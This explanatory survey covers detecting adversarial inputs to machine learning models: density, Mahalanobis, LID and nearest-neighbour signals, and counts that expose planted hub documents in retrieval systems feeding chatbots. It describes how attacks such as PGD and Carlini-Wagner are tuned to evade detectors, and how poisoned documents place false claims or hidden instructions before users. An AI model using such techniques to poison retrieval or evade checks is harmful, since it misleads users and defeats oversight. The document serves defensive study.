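# Detecting adversarial inputs to deployed machine learning models from data and prediction signals

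## What is an adversarial input, and what does a detector measure?

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained machine learning model handle it wrongly. The model is usually a classifier, which is trained on labelled examples to assign each new input to a class, such as spam or not spam. The attacker changes only the input, not the model or its training data. A detector runs beside the model, computes a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Researchers have based these scores on signals such as how unusual an input is, how the most similar examples in the data are labelled, how stable the model's prediction is, and whether a user keeps sending nearly identical inputs.

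Adversarial inputs are older than modern neural networks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, list attacks on spam filters from 2004. They also describe a fraud case in which, according to US prosecutors, a man wore wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service. Wide interest began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which showed that changes too small to see could alter a network's answer about an image. Separately trained networks often misread the same altered images. The paper called these images "adversarial examples", the term most of the literature uses for adversarial inputs.

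### Many small changes, one large effect

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to simple arithmetic. A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the products, and chooses a class by whether the total is above or below zero. If an attacker moves each of *n* features by ε in the direction that pushes the total toward the wrong class, the total shifts by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average absolute value of the weights. The shift therefore grows with the number of features, even when no feature may move by more than ε.

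A hypothetical classifier tells pictures of a 3 from pictures of a 7. Each picture has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05 and adds the results, and a positive total means "3". One picture has a total of +3.0, which a logistic model converts to a 95% probability of "3". An attacker then changes every pixel by 0.1, darkening those with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights. If no pixel is too close to black or white to change by that much, the total falls by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92, to −0.92, and the answer becomes "7" with a probability of about 72%.

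If each pixel instead went up or down by 0.1 on a coin toss, the changes would mostly cancel, and the total would typically move by only 0.14. Both altered pictures contain the same amount of change, so a detector that measured only the amount of noise could not tell the harmful one from the harmless one.

Real classifiers behave much like the invented one. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained a logistic model to separate handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel's value by 0.25. They argued that deep networks are close enough to linear to share the weakness. Their best-known example is a photograph of a panda that a network labelled "gibbon" after a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reprints the example with the network's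 confidence, which was higher for the wrong label (99.3%) than for the correct one (57.7%).

### The perturbation budget and the attacks

An attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a gibbon, so experiments set a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured by a stated distance. Most work on images uses one of two distances. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the example above, the altered 3 lies at an L-infinity distance of 0.1 from the original and at an L2 distance of 2.8. Turning one black pixel white is a change of 1 under both distances. That exceeds an L-infinity budget of 0.1 but not an L2 budget of 2.8, so budgets under different distances are not comparable.

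The budget is a proxy for whether the right answer has stayed the same, which is harder to measure. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call limits of this kind a poor match for real threats but a useful, well-defined test. The match is worse outside images. Altered malware must still do its damage, whatever its distance from the original. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) notes that an attacker can feasibly add content to a malicious PDF file but not remove it. With text, an edit can change the meaning and therefore the right answer. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, asked two other language models to answer each edited text and counted an attack only if both still gave the original answer. On one model, nearly half of the apparent successes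 failed this check, and the measured success rate fell from 69.7% to 36.6%.

Three attacks recur in experiments on detectors. All three use the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the model's error and how fast the error rises.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction in a single step: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), where L is the model's error.
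- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching similar levels of error, which suggests that other gradient methods would find little more.
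- The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. It minimises ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ falls as the wrong label overtakes its rivals and c sets the balance between the two aims. A further setting, κ, fixes how clearly the wrong label has to win.

FGSM is the weakest of the three attacks. Carlini and colleagues advise against testing with it alone, so passing such a test is weak evidence that a detector works.

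The image sets are also standard. MNIST holds 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes. SVHN contains digits from photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand everyday categories. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, warn against judging a defence on MNIST alone, because several defences that made attacks somewhat harder on MNIST had almost no effect on CIFAR-10.

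Newer models are still vulnerable. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran ordinary PGD on publicly available image models and gave the resulting pictures to six commercial systems that answer questions about images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Across hundreds of attempts on two kinds of task, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. Lan and colleagues used the same limit of 8/255 per pixel, but their optimised image changes transferred only weakly to many of the models they tested. The different aims of the attacks may explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues made the image model's internal representation of one picture resemble that of another, while Lan and colleagues tried to change the final answer. On text, all 24 models that had not been used to select the attacks made errors. Those attacks had already fooled other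 models, so the result shows how widespread the weakness is but is weak evidence of how often a new attack would work.

### Score, threshold and response

*Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* (Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) surveys detectors that engineers can attach to a model after training. Each detector turns an input into a number, called the signal, and raises an alarm if the signal crosses a threshold. Engineers choose separately how the system responds to an alarm. It can reject the input, send it to a person, or fall back on a safer option, such as a second model or a cautious default.

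Many signals compare the new input with stored ones. A neural network processes an input in layers, and the activations of an inner layer form a list of numbers, often hundreds long. That list is a point in feature space, where two pictures of pandas in different poses can be close together even though their pixels have little in common. (Older security papers, including Biggio and colleagues', use "feature space" to refer to the measured properties that enter the classifier.) The defender keeps a reference set of normal examples, usually with their labels, and finds the *k* examples closest to the new input, called its nearest neighbours. The score can be their average distance from the input, or the share whose label differs from the model's prediction.

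At a given threshold, a detector has a true-positive rate, the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and a false-positive rate, the share of normal inputs it flags. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a detector that flags everything catches every attack. Carlini and Wagner retested a detector that uses a second neural network trained to distinguish adversarial images from normal ones. It caught 98% of the attacks on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, for which its designers had made no claims, it flagged 40% of normal images when set to catch 70% of attacks.

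Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Papers often summarize this trade-off with one number, the AUC, which is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. But two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of attacks at a low false alarm rate. A detector that scores half of all adversarial inputs above every normal input, and cannot tell the other half from normal ones, has an AUC of 0.75 and catches half the attacks with no false alarms. Another that scores every adversarial input just above 75% of normal inputs also has an AUC of 0.75, but it catches nothing until the defender accepts false alarms on a quarter of normal traffic. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the full curve of one rate against the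 other.

The people who respond to alarms care most about precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks. Precision depends on the detector's true positive rate, its false positive rate, and the base rate, which is the share of all inputs that are adversarial. Researchers often set the base rate at one half in laboratory tests, but it may be tiny on a live system.

### What a live system can and cannot observe

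In an experiment, the researcher alters a normal picture with a known label and checks whether the model's answer is now wrong. The defender of a live system receives only the altered picture. Without the original, the defender can't measure how much the picture was changed. The defender also lacks the true label, since the model is there to predict it. The missing label matters more, because the definition of an adversarial input depends on the model's answer being wrong.

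The defender still has the input itself, the model's prediction with its confidence and inner activations, the reference set, and any record of earlier queries. The defender can also alter the input slightly, run the model again and compare the answers. Every signal comes from these sources and is indirect evidence of tampering, since an odd input may have an innocent cause. Bulusu and colleagues separate intentional anomalies, which an attacker designs against a particular model, from unintentional ones, such as a kind of object that the training data never contained. A high score may correctly mark either kind as untrustworthy, even though only intentional anomalies are attacks.

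The missing labels also affect how defenders can tune the detector. They can easily set the false-positive rate by scoring several thousand normal inputs and placing the threshold so that, say, 1% of them lie above it. The rate will hold as long as the traffic resembles that sample. Estimating the true-positive rate requires adversarial inputs, and defenders mostly have ones they made themselves with published attacks.

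True labels sometimes arrive later, but getting them takes manual work. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords) that sent the cases it marked as uncertain to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers identified 100 adversarial inputs. Their manual analysis also showed that the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than using gradients.

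### What the attacker knows

An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from their knowledge of the detector. Access to the model ranges from white-box, where the attacker fully knows its design and parameters, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. Black-box attackers can still succeed by estimating gradients from repeated queries. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Attackers can also build a substitute model, attack that, and rely on the altered inputs to transfer to the original.

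Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge about the detector. An unaware attacker ("zero-knowledge" in their terms) doesn't know that a detector exists. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the type of detector and how its owner trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. A fully informed attacker has everything, including the detector's parameters. The unaware attacker can mount only a fixed attack, which targets the model alone, while the other two can mount an adaptive attack, which is designed to fool both the model and the detector. A fixed attack may still be white-box, since the attacker can know every parameter of the model while knowing nothing about the detector. Most published detection rates come from such attacks.

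Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying the unaware attacker, and call success against one "an absolute bare-minimum". They invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, the security rule that a system should stay safe even when its workings are public. Designs leak, and an attacker who can send queries may infer much of the rest. Wagner and Carlini included the unaware attacker in 2017 only to show that some detectors failed even against that attacker, and Carlini and colleagues report that the pair regret not saying so explicitly.

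The phishing case complicates the argument a little. Those attackers used crude tricks and showed no sign of having studied the defence, so an unaware attacker is realistic. But their tricks were unlike the gradient attacks on which researchers usually test detectors. The system's owner could not have predicted from a detector's high detection rate against FGSM or PGD how many cropped and blurred pages the detector would catch.

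## Do adversarial inputs lie in unusual places among the data?

Many detectors assume that an adversarial input lies just outside the region that normal data occupy. Setting the 784 pixels of an MNIST picture at random almost never produces a digit, so real digits fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pictures. Researchers often describe that part as a manifold, a thin curved sheet with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Moving along the sheet visibly changes a digit, for example by altering its slant, and eventually turns it into another digit. An adversarial change alters the model's answer but not the digit a person sees. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, reasoned that such a change must push the picture off the sheet.

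The altered picture may end up far from the sheet of the class that the model now predicts, and then a detector should be able to spot it by its distance from that class's examples. It may also end up close to that sheet, either near the boundary between the two classes or in a pocket well away from the boundary, and then distance is an unreliable signal. Detectors estimate an input's position from stored examples because nobody knows the sheet's exact shape. Bulusu and colleagues note that the edge of the normal region is especially hard to define in a network's feature space.

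### Kernel density

Feinman and colleagues measured how crowded the training data are around an input, using the activations of the network's last hidden layer as coordinates. If the model predicts class *t*, the score is

K(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

The sum runs over the training examples xᵢ with label *t*, |Xₜ| is their number, and φ(x) is the list of activations for x. A training example at the same point as the input adds 1 to the sum, one at distance σ adds 0.37, and one at distance 2σ adds 0.02. A low score means the input has few close neighbours in the class the model has assigned to it, so the detector raises an alarm. Carlini and Wagner print the formula without the minus sign, which would give the highest scores to the most distant inputs.

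The defender has to choose the bandwidth σ. If it is too small, the estimate has a spike at every training example and gaps between them, and if it is too large, the estimate blurs the classes into their surroundings. The best value also varies between data sets. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, chose 3.79 for MNIST and 0.26 for CIFAR-10.

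In the study that introduced density as a detection signal, Feinman and colleagues followed a few MNIST digits through an attack that takes many small steps. With each step the density under the true class fell and the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the point where the model changed its answer. On MNIST, over 90% of attacked images had a lower density than their originals, for every attack tested. On CIFAR-10 the share ranged from 99%, for an attack that kept going long after the answer had changed, down to 70% for FGSM, so about 30% of the FGSM images had not moved to a sparser place.

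A defender doesn't have the original input to compare against and has to apply one threshold to all inputs. Feinman and colleagues' full detector combined density with a measure of how much the model's predictions vary. Its AUC was 0.926 on MNIST and 0.855 on CIFAR-10 when clean and randomly noisy images both counted as normal.

### Mahalanobis distance

Kernel density treats every direction in feature space alike. But the activations for a class may vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another, and a small move in the second direction is then much more suspicious. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, took this into account with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from an average relative to the usual spread in that direction. Their score is

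M(x) = max over classes c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here f(x) is the list of activations, μ_c is the average list for class *c*, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary around their class averages and how they vary together. All classes share one Σ. The score is minus the squared distance to the closest class, so the detector flags inputs with very negative scores.

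Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the two are uncorrelated. An input that lies an ordinary distance of 1 unit from its class average in the first direction has a squared Mahalanobis distance of (1/2)² = 0.25. If it lies the same ordinary distance away in the second direction, its squared Mahalanobis distance is (1/0.1)² = 100.

Lee and colleagues computed the score at several layers and combined the scores using weights. They first changed each input slightly to raise its score, which helped separate normal inputs from abnormal ones. The class averages and the covariance come from normal training data alone, but the layer weights come from a small classifier trained on normal and adversarial examples, so the complete detector depends on examples of known attacks.

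On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet network, the detector had an AUC of 0.958 against the Carlini-Wagner attack, versus 0.559 for one that combined kernel density with the model's confidence. When Lee and colleagues trained the detector only on FGSM examples, its AUC against Carlini-Wagner fell only slightly, to 0.939. Against DeepFool, an attack that steps toward the nearest class boundary, it fell from 0.916 to 0.781.

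Researchers still use the Mahalanobis score as a baseline and as a starting point for new detectors. In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticise the shared covariance because classes can have different shapes and a few bad examples in the reference set can distort an ordinary average. Their version gives each class its own covariance and uses estimates that discount suspect examples or individual activations. In a test on medical images, *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that the Mahalanobis detector was less accurate and more prone to false alarms than a simpler detector that adds random noise to the image, on all three networks tried. The comparison may understate the Mahalanobis detector's performance, because on one network it needed too much computation to use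 more than a single layer.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues looked at how the distances to an input's neighbours are spread out. On a line, doubling the search radius around a point doubles the number of evenly scattered neighbours inside it. On a flat sheet the number grows fourfold, and in *m* dimensions it grows by a factor of 2ᵐ. The growth rate therefore reveals how many dimensions the data locally fill. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is this growth rate in the immediate surroundings of a point. Ma and colleagues estimated it from the distances r₁ to r_k to the *k* nearest neighbours:

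LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

With *k* = 4 and neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the ratios to the largest distance are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Their logarithms are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0, which average −0.592, so the LID is 1/0.592, or about 1.7. For neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the ratios are 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, the logarithms average −0.080, and the LID is about 12.5. Four neighbours give only a rough estimate. Points spaced evenly along a line should have an LID of 1, but the formula gives 1.7 for four neighbours at distances 1 to 4 and 1.14 for 20 neighbours at distances 1 to 20.

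The same arithmetic shows why leaving the sheet should raise the LID. Suppose the input with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 lies on a straight line with them. If an attacker lifts it 3 units off the line, the distances become 3.2, 3.6, 4.2 and 5. No neighbour is very close any more and the distances are more alike, so the LID rises from 1.7 to 4.2. Ma and colleagues give a related explanation. An attack can change every coordinate of the input, so it isn't confined to the few directions in which normal data vary, and the altered input is likely to have neighbours from several different sheets. Together, those neighbours span more dimensions than any one sheet.

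LID can also separate two points that have the same density around them. If one input has neighbours at distances 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8, and another has neighbours at 1, 2, 3 and 4, the average distance is 2.5 for both, so a detector that scores average distance gives both the same score. The LID is 8.5 for the first input and 1.7 for the second. Ma and colleagues drew a similar case with a normal and an adversarial point, each with 50 neighbours nearby, an average neighbour distance of 0.19 and a kernel density of 0.92. The LID was 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

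### Results under fixed attacks

Ma and colleagues tested LID on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For each data set they trained a network, discarded the test images it got wrong, and used 80% of the rest to train the detector and 20% to test it. Each normal image had an attacked copy and a copy with the same amount of random noise, and the noisy copies counted as normal. They estimated an image's LID at each layer from the distances to its 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 normal images, then combined the layers' estimates into a score with logistic regression. Small batches reduce the computation needed to find neighbours but make each LID estimate noisy, and batches of 1,000 improved detection further.

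The basic iterative method repeats small FGSM steps, and the saliency-map attack changes a few influential pixels at a time. The AUCs on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

| Fixed attack | Kernel density | LID |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.649 | 0.824 |
| Basic iterative method, stopping when the answer changes | 0.684 | 0.825 |
| Basic iterative method, 50 steps | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Saliency-map attack | 0.858 | 0.959 |
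| Carlini-Wagner | 0.914 | 0.989 |

LID did better in every row. Most of the difference between attacked and normal images appeared in the last layers of the network, and the earlier convolutional layers contributed little. A detector trained only on FGSM examples still reached 0.933 against Carlini-Wagner, which suggests that different attacks leave similar traces.

Oddly, FGSM, the weakest attack, was the hardest to detect. Lee and colleagues found nearly the reverse when they ran LID on CIFAR-10 with their own networks. On ResNet, LID's AUC was 0.997 against FGSM and 0.822 against Carlini-Wagner. The two teams used different networks, and Lee and colleagues trained the detectors on 10% of the test images rather than 80%. Whatever the cause, LID's AUC with one combination of network, attack settings and training data may be a poor guide to its AUC with another.

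*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) shows that changing an attack's settings can greatly reduce detection. Lu and colleagues varied κ, the confidence setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Ma and colleagues had used κ = 0, which leaves the image barely across the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.99 and a detection rate of 89% at that setting. At κ = 20 the AUC was 0.83 and the detection rate 43%, and at κ = 40 the detection rate was 40%. Detection fell even though the attacks were fixed and the researchers had trained each detector on the same attack and setting that it faced. Training one detector on all the settings together did not help, as its detection rate stayed below 45% for every attack.

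Lu and colleagues also made adversarial images on one network and gave them to another. On CIFAR-10, the LID detector flagged only 1% of the Carlini-Wagner images made at κ = 0, but the second network classified 96% of those images correctly, so there were few successful attacks to detect. The MNIST results are better evidence against LID. At κ = 40, a related attack that favours changes to fewer pixels fooled the second network about 98% of the time, and the detector flagged only 31% of the images.

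Carlini and Wagner's kernel density results challenge the premise that adversarial inputs lie in unusual places. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they found the closest adversarial version they could and compared the two densities. The adversarial image had the higher density in 80% of cases, so the attack had moved it to a more ordinary place. This can happen because the score measures density within the class the model predicts, and the attack changes that class. An unusual photograph of a truck may have few trucks near it in feature space, while its altered version lands among typical ships.

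Feinman and colleagues had found lower density for 92% of their Carlini-Wagner images on the same data set. The experiments differed in at least two ways. Feinman and colleagues used a version of the attack that limits the number of changed pixels, while Carlini and Wagner minimised the L2 distance. Carlini and Wagner's network was also more accurate (91.5% against 82.6%). Ma and colleagues also found that kernel density can work on CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 0.914. Low density is therefore common among adversarial inputs in some experiments, but an input doesn't need it to fool a model.

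*GradID* (2025) measures the intrinsic dimension of the model's gradients instead of its activations, and detected at least 92.7% of the images from each of five attacks on CIFAR-10. Its thresholds are the 10th and 90th percentiles of the values for normal images, so if every value outside that range raises an alarm, about one in five normal images will be flagged.

### The blank borders of MNIST

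An earlier signal seemed to separate normal and adversarial images very clearly. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of patterns and ranks the patterns by how much they vary across the data. The lowest-ranked patterns hardly vary in normal images. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that these patterns contributed much more to adversarial images, which fits the idea that attacks push images off the sheet in directions that normal data never take.

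Carlini and Wagner reproduced the result on MNIST and traced it to the black border around each digit. The makers of MNIST centred each digit in a larger black square, so the pixels near the edge are almost always exactly zero. The lowest-ranked patterns consist mostly of these edge pixels, and the last 74 of the 784 patterns together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Ordinary attacks change every pixel slightly, including those at the edge, so the detector was in effect checking whether the border was still black.

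Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and normal images on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border. Even on MNIST, an attacker could probably avoid detection by leaving the edge pixels unchanged, and a harmless scan with a grey smudge in the corner might trigger a false alarm.

### Why small changes can reorder neighbours

Detectors that rely on nearest neighbours have a further weakness, which follows from the definition of LID. Suppose an attacker wants to move a stored example from 100th nearest neighbour of an input into the nearest 10. The attacker has to push the example straight toward the input until it is as close as the current 10th neighbour. If *x* is the example's starting distance from the input and *t* is the 10th neighbour's distance, the push has to cover a fraction 1 − t/x of *x*.

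In a neighbourhood with local intrinsic dimensionality ℓ, the number of points within distance *r* grows like r^ℓ. The distance to the *k*-th neighbour therefore grows like k^(1/ℓ), and the fraction of the distance that the example has to cover is roughly 1 − (10/100)^(1/ℓ). This is 37% when ℓ is 5 and only 7% when ℓ is 30. For large ℓ the fraction is close to ln(100/10)/ℓ, so doubling the dimensionality roughly halves it. The four-neighbour examples above show the same effect. Making the farthest neighbour as close as the nearest means cutting its distance by 75% when the distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, but by only 15% when they are 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.

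In *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval*, Furon (2022) showed that this formula gives only the typical push required. Neighbour distances vary by chance from one input to the next, so a slightly larger push succeeds only with some probability. This contradicts an earlier theorem by Laurent Amsaleg and co-authors, which held that any larger push was certain to work. Furon derived the full distribution of the required push, which closely matched measurements on six data sets, four of them with a billion points each. Image features from CIFAR and ImageNet often had an ℓ above 30, but ℓ was often below 5 in three of the billion-point collections, two of them from web search. The danger therefore varies a great deal between applications.

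The theory concerns movements in feature space, whereas an attacker edits an image's pixels. Small changes to those pixels can still move the image's features a long way. The argument also applies if the attacker alters the input instead of the stored examples, or pushes a neighbour away instead of bringing one closer.

### Hubs in retrieval systems

In a search system, the adversarial input can be a stored document. Many chatbots answer questions with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches relevant documents for the language model to read. The program turns each document and each query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and fetches the *k* documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. In spaces with many dimensions, a few points, called hubs, are naturally among the nearest neighbours of very many others. An attacker who can add a document to the collection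 can craft one that becomes a hub, and so place false claims or hidden instructions in front of many users without changing the models.

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack on image search in which a single planted item, built with only 100 sample queries, was the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries. In the results for any one query, the planted item looks normal because it is a close match. It stands out when the defender counts, for each item, how many queries have it among their nearest neighbours.

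In one test, Habler and colleagues ran 10,000 sample queries against a collection of 5,010 items, and each query returned 20 items. Across the 200,000 results, an item appeared about 40 times on average. A hub returned for 20% of queries appears 2,000 times.

The detector scores each item by how far its count is from the median, because hubs distort averages. If five items have counts of 38, 39, 40, 41 and 2,000, the average is 432 and the standard deviation is 784, so the hub is only 2 standard deviations above average. The median is 40, and the median distance from it is 1. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and on this scale the hub's score is above 1,300. Habler and colleagues also give more weight to appearances near the top of the results. Two other checks test whether the queries that return an item come from many unrelated topics, and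 whether the item keeps appearing when the queries change slightly.

In tests on two image collections of about 5,000 items, each with ten planted hubs, reviewing only the 10 highest-scoring items found nine of the ten hubs. Reviewing the top 20 found all ten, with ten false alarms. In a collection of financial texts, the five highest-scoring items were exactly the five planted hubs.

The method depends on hubs being rare. When planted items made up at most 2% of a collection, the AUC was 1.00 in all five collections tested. At 30%, the average AUC was 0.82, and the AUC for a collection of program code was 0.62, because the planted items had begun to shift the median. Habler and colleagues consider attacks on that scale unlikely and easy to notice by other means.

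Hubs aimed at one topic are harder to find. When a collection contained ten of them and 15 harmless items that were popular across all topics, harmless items filled the top ten, and the detector caught none of the attacks. The AUC was still 0.995 because the planted hubs scored above nearly everything else in the collection. Repeating the count with queries from only the targeted topic exposed all ten hubs.

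Habler and colleagues also ran the detector on a million web passages with no planted hubs. No passage scored above 10, while the planted hubs in the earlier tests scored between 13 and 17. The gap is encouraging, but the scores come from different collections, and the comparison would have been stronger with hubs planted among the million passages. The tests also used fixed attacks, and the paper leaves attackers who know about the detector to future work.

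A periodic scan leaves a planted document active until the next scan. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, instead check each document before it enters the collection. They keep a set of test queries and record, for each query *j*, the similarity τⱼ of its tenth-best match. The score of a new document *d* is the share of test queries whose top ten it would enter:

h(d) = (1/M) · Σ 1[⟨d, qⱼ⟩ > τⱼ]

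Here M is the number of test queries, ⟨d, qⱼ⟩ is the similarity between the document and query *j*, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With 100,000 documents and 5,571 test queries, the threshold was 0.0007, so the check quarantined any document that would enter the top ten for about four or more test queries. It added about 3% to the time needed to store a document.

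At that threshold the check caught every hub designed to attract queries of all kinds. Those hubs were embeddings, lists of numbers that may not correspond to any text a person could submit. When Pathak and Sharma built hubs from real words and word fragments, which produced unreadable but valid text, the check caught 91% of them on average over five runs, with a low of 79%. The result also depended on the embedding model. With one of the five models tested, the check caught only 58% of the hubs aimed at a single topic.

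Pathak and Sharma found no reliable benefit from counting each topic separately, although this had fixed Habler and colleagues' detector. They attribute this to embeddings tending to point in broadly similar directions, so a document that attracts many queries on one topic also attracts some from other topics. A threshold also doesn't limit how many documents can be flagged, so harmless documents can't crowd out malicious ones. The exception was COVID-19 research, a narrow and isolated topic where an effective hub could escape both kinds of count.

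False alarms were concentrated among the documents that queries retrieved most often in the clean collection. The check quarantined 862 of the top 1,000, compared with 1.2% of randomly chosen documents and 1.1% of general overviews and definitions, which might be expected to match too many queries. The frequently retrieved documents are legitimate, natural hubs, but by this measure they look just like planted ones. Pathak and Sharma conclude that the defender needs a different kind of evidence to separate them, such as where the document came from.

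## Do the neighbours of an adversarial input contradict the predicted label?

A detector that scores only distance or density will miss an altered truck image that falls among typical ship images. A defender can also use the labels in the reference set to check whether the examples most similar to an input carry the label that the model predicts. If the model predicts "gibbon" but eight of the image's ten nearest neighbours are pandas, either the image is hard to classify or someone has tampered with it.

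Whether the neighbours contradict the predicted label depends largely on which layer of the network the defender searches. A network computes its answer from its last hidden layer, so inputs that are close together in that layer usually get the same answer. An attack that changes the answer has normally moved the input toward the wrong class in that layer, so the input's new neighbours tend to belong to that class. For example, a truck misclassified as a ship will tend to have ships as neighbours. To find a contradiction, the defender may have to search earlier layers or choose the comparison examples in some other way.

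### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, compared the prediction with neighbours at every layer. Their method leaves the trained network unchanged. The defender runs the training examples through the network once and stores their activations, then handles each new input *x* in four steps:

1. Run *x* through the network and record its activations at each layer.
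2. At each layer, find the *k* training examples with the most similar activations and list their labels.
3. For each possible label *j*, count the neighbours across all layers whose label is not *j*. This count is the nonconformity α(x, j).
4. Compare the count with those of a calibration set, which consists of labelled normal examples that the network never trained on. The count for a calibration example is the number of neighbours that disagree with its true label.

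The comparison gives a p-value for each label:

p_j(x) = (number of calibration examples with a count of at least α(x, j)) / (number of calibration examples)

The method predicts the label with the highest p-value, and that p-value is the prediction's credibility. Low credibility means that even the best-supported label has less support among the neighbours than the labels of normal examples usually have. Papernot and McDaniel also define "confidence" as 1 minus the second-highest p-value.

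Suppose a network has three layers, *k* is 5, and an attacker has altered a picture of a panda so that the network classifies it as a gibbon. In each of the first two layers, four of the picture's neighbours are pandas and one is a gibbon. In the last layer, one is a panda and four are gibbons. Across the three layers, 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 neighbours have a label other than "gibbon", and 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 have a label other than "panda".

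The calibration set has 20 examples. Nine of them have no dissenting neighbours, four have one, three have two, two have four, one has seven and one has ten. Only one example has nine or more, so the p-value of "gibbon" is 1/20 = 0.05. Two have six or more, so the p-value of "panda" is 2/20 = 0.10. The method therefore correctly predicts "panda", but with a credibility of only 0.10. Its confidence is 0.95, which is one minus the p-value of the runner-up, "gibbon". An unaltered panda with one dissenting neighbour out of 15 would have a credibility of 11/20 = 0.55.

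The defender can also use the p-values to set the threshold. If normal traffic resembles the calibration set, about 5% of normal inputs have a p-value of 0.05 or less for their true label. Credibility is the highest p-value over all labels, so it is never lower than the true label's p-value, and an alarm for credibility of 0.05 or less flags at most about 5% of normal inputs. The size of the calibration set limits how strict the threshold can be: with 750 examples, p-values move in steps of 1/750, so the defender cannot reliably set a false-positive rate much below 0.13%.

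Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer and calibration sets of 750 or 850 examples. They tested the method on MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, which contains photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign. On normal images, the method's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the network's. The table gives the share of attacked images that the method and the network each classified correctly.

| Data set | Fixed attack | Network alone | With neighbours |
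|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | Basic iterative method | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | Basic iterative method | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | Basic iterative method | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | Carlini-Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

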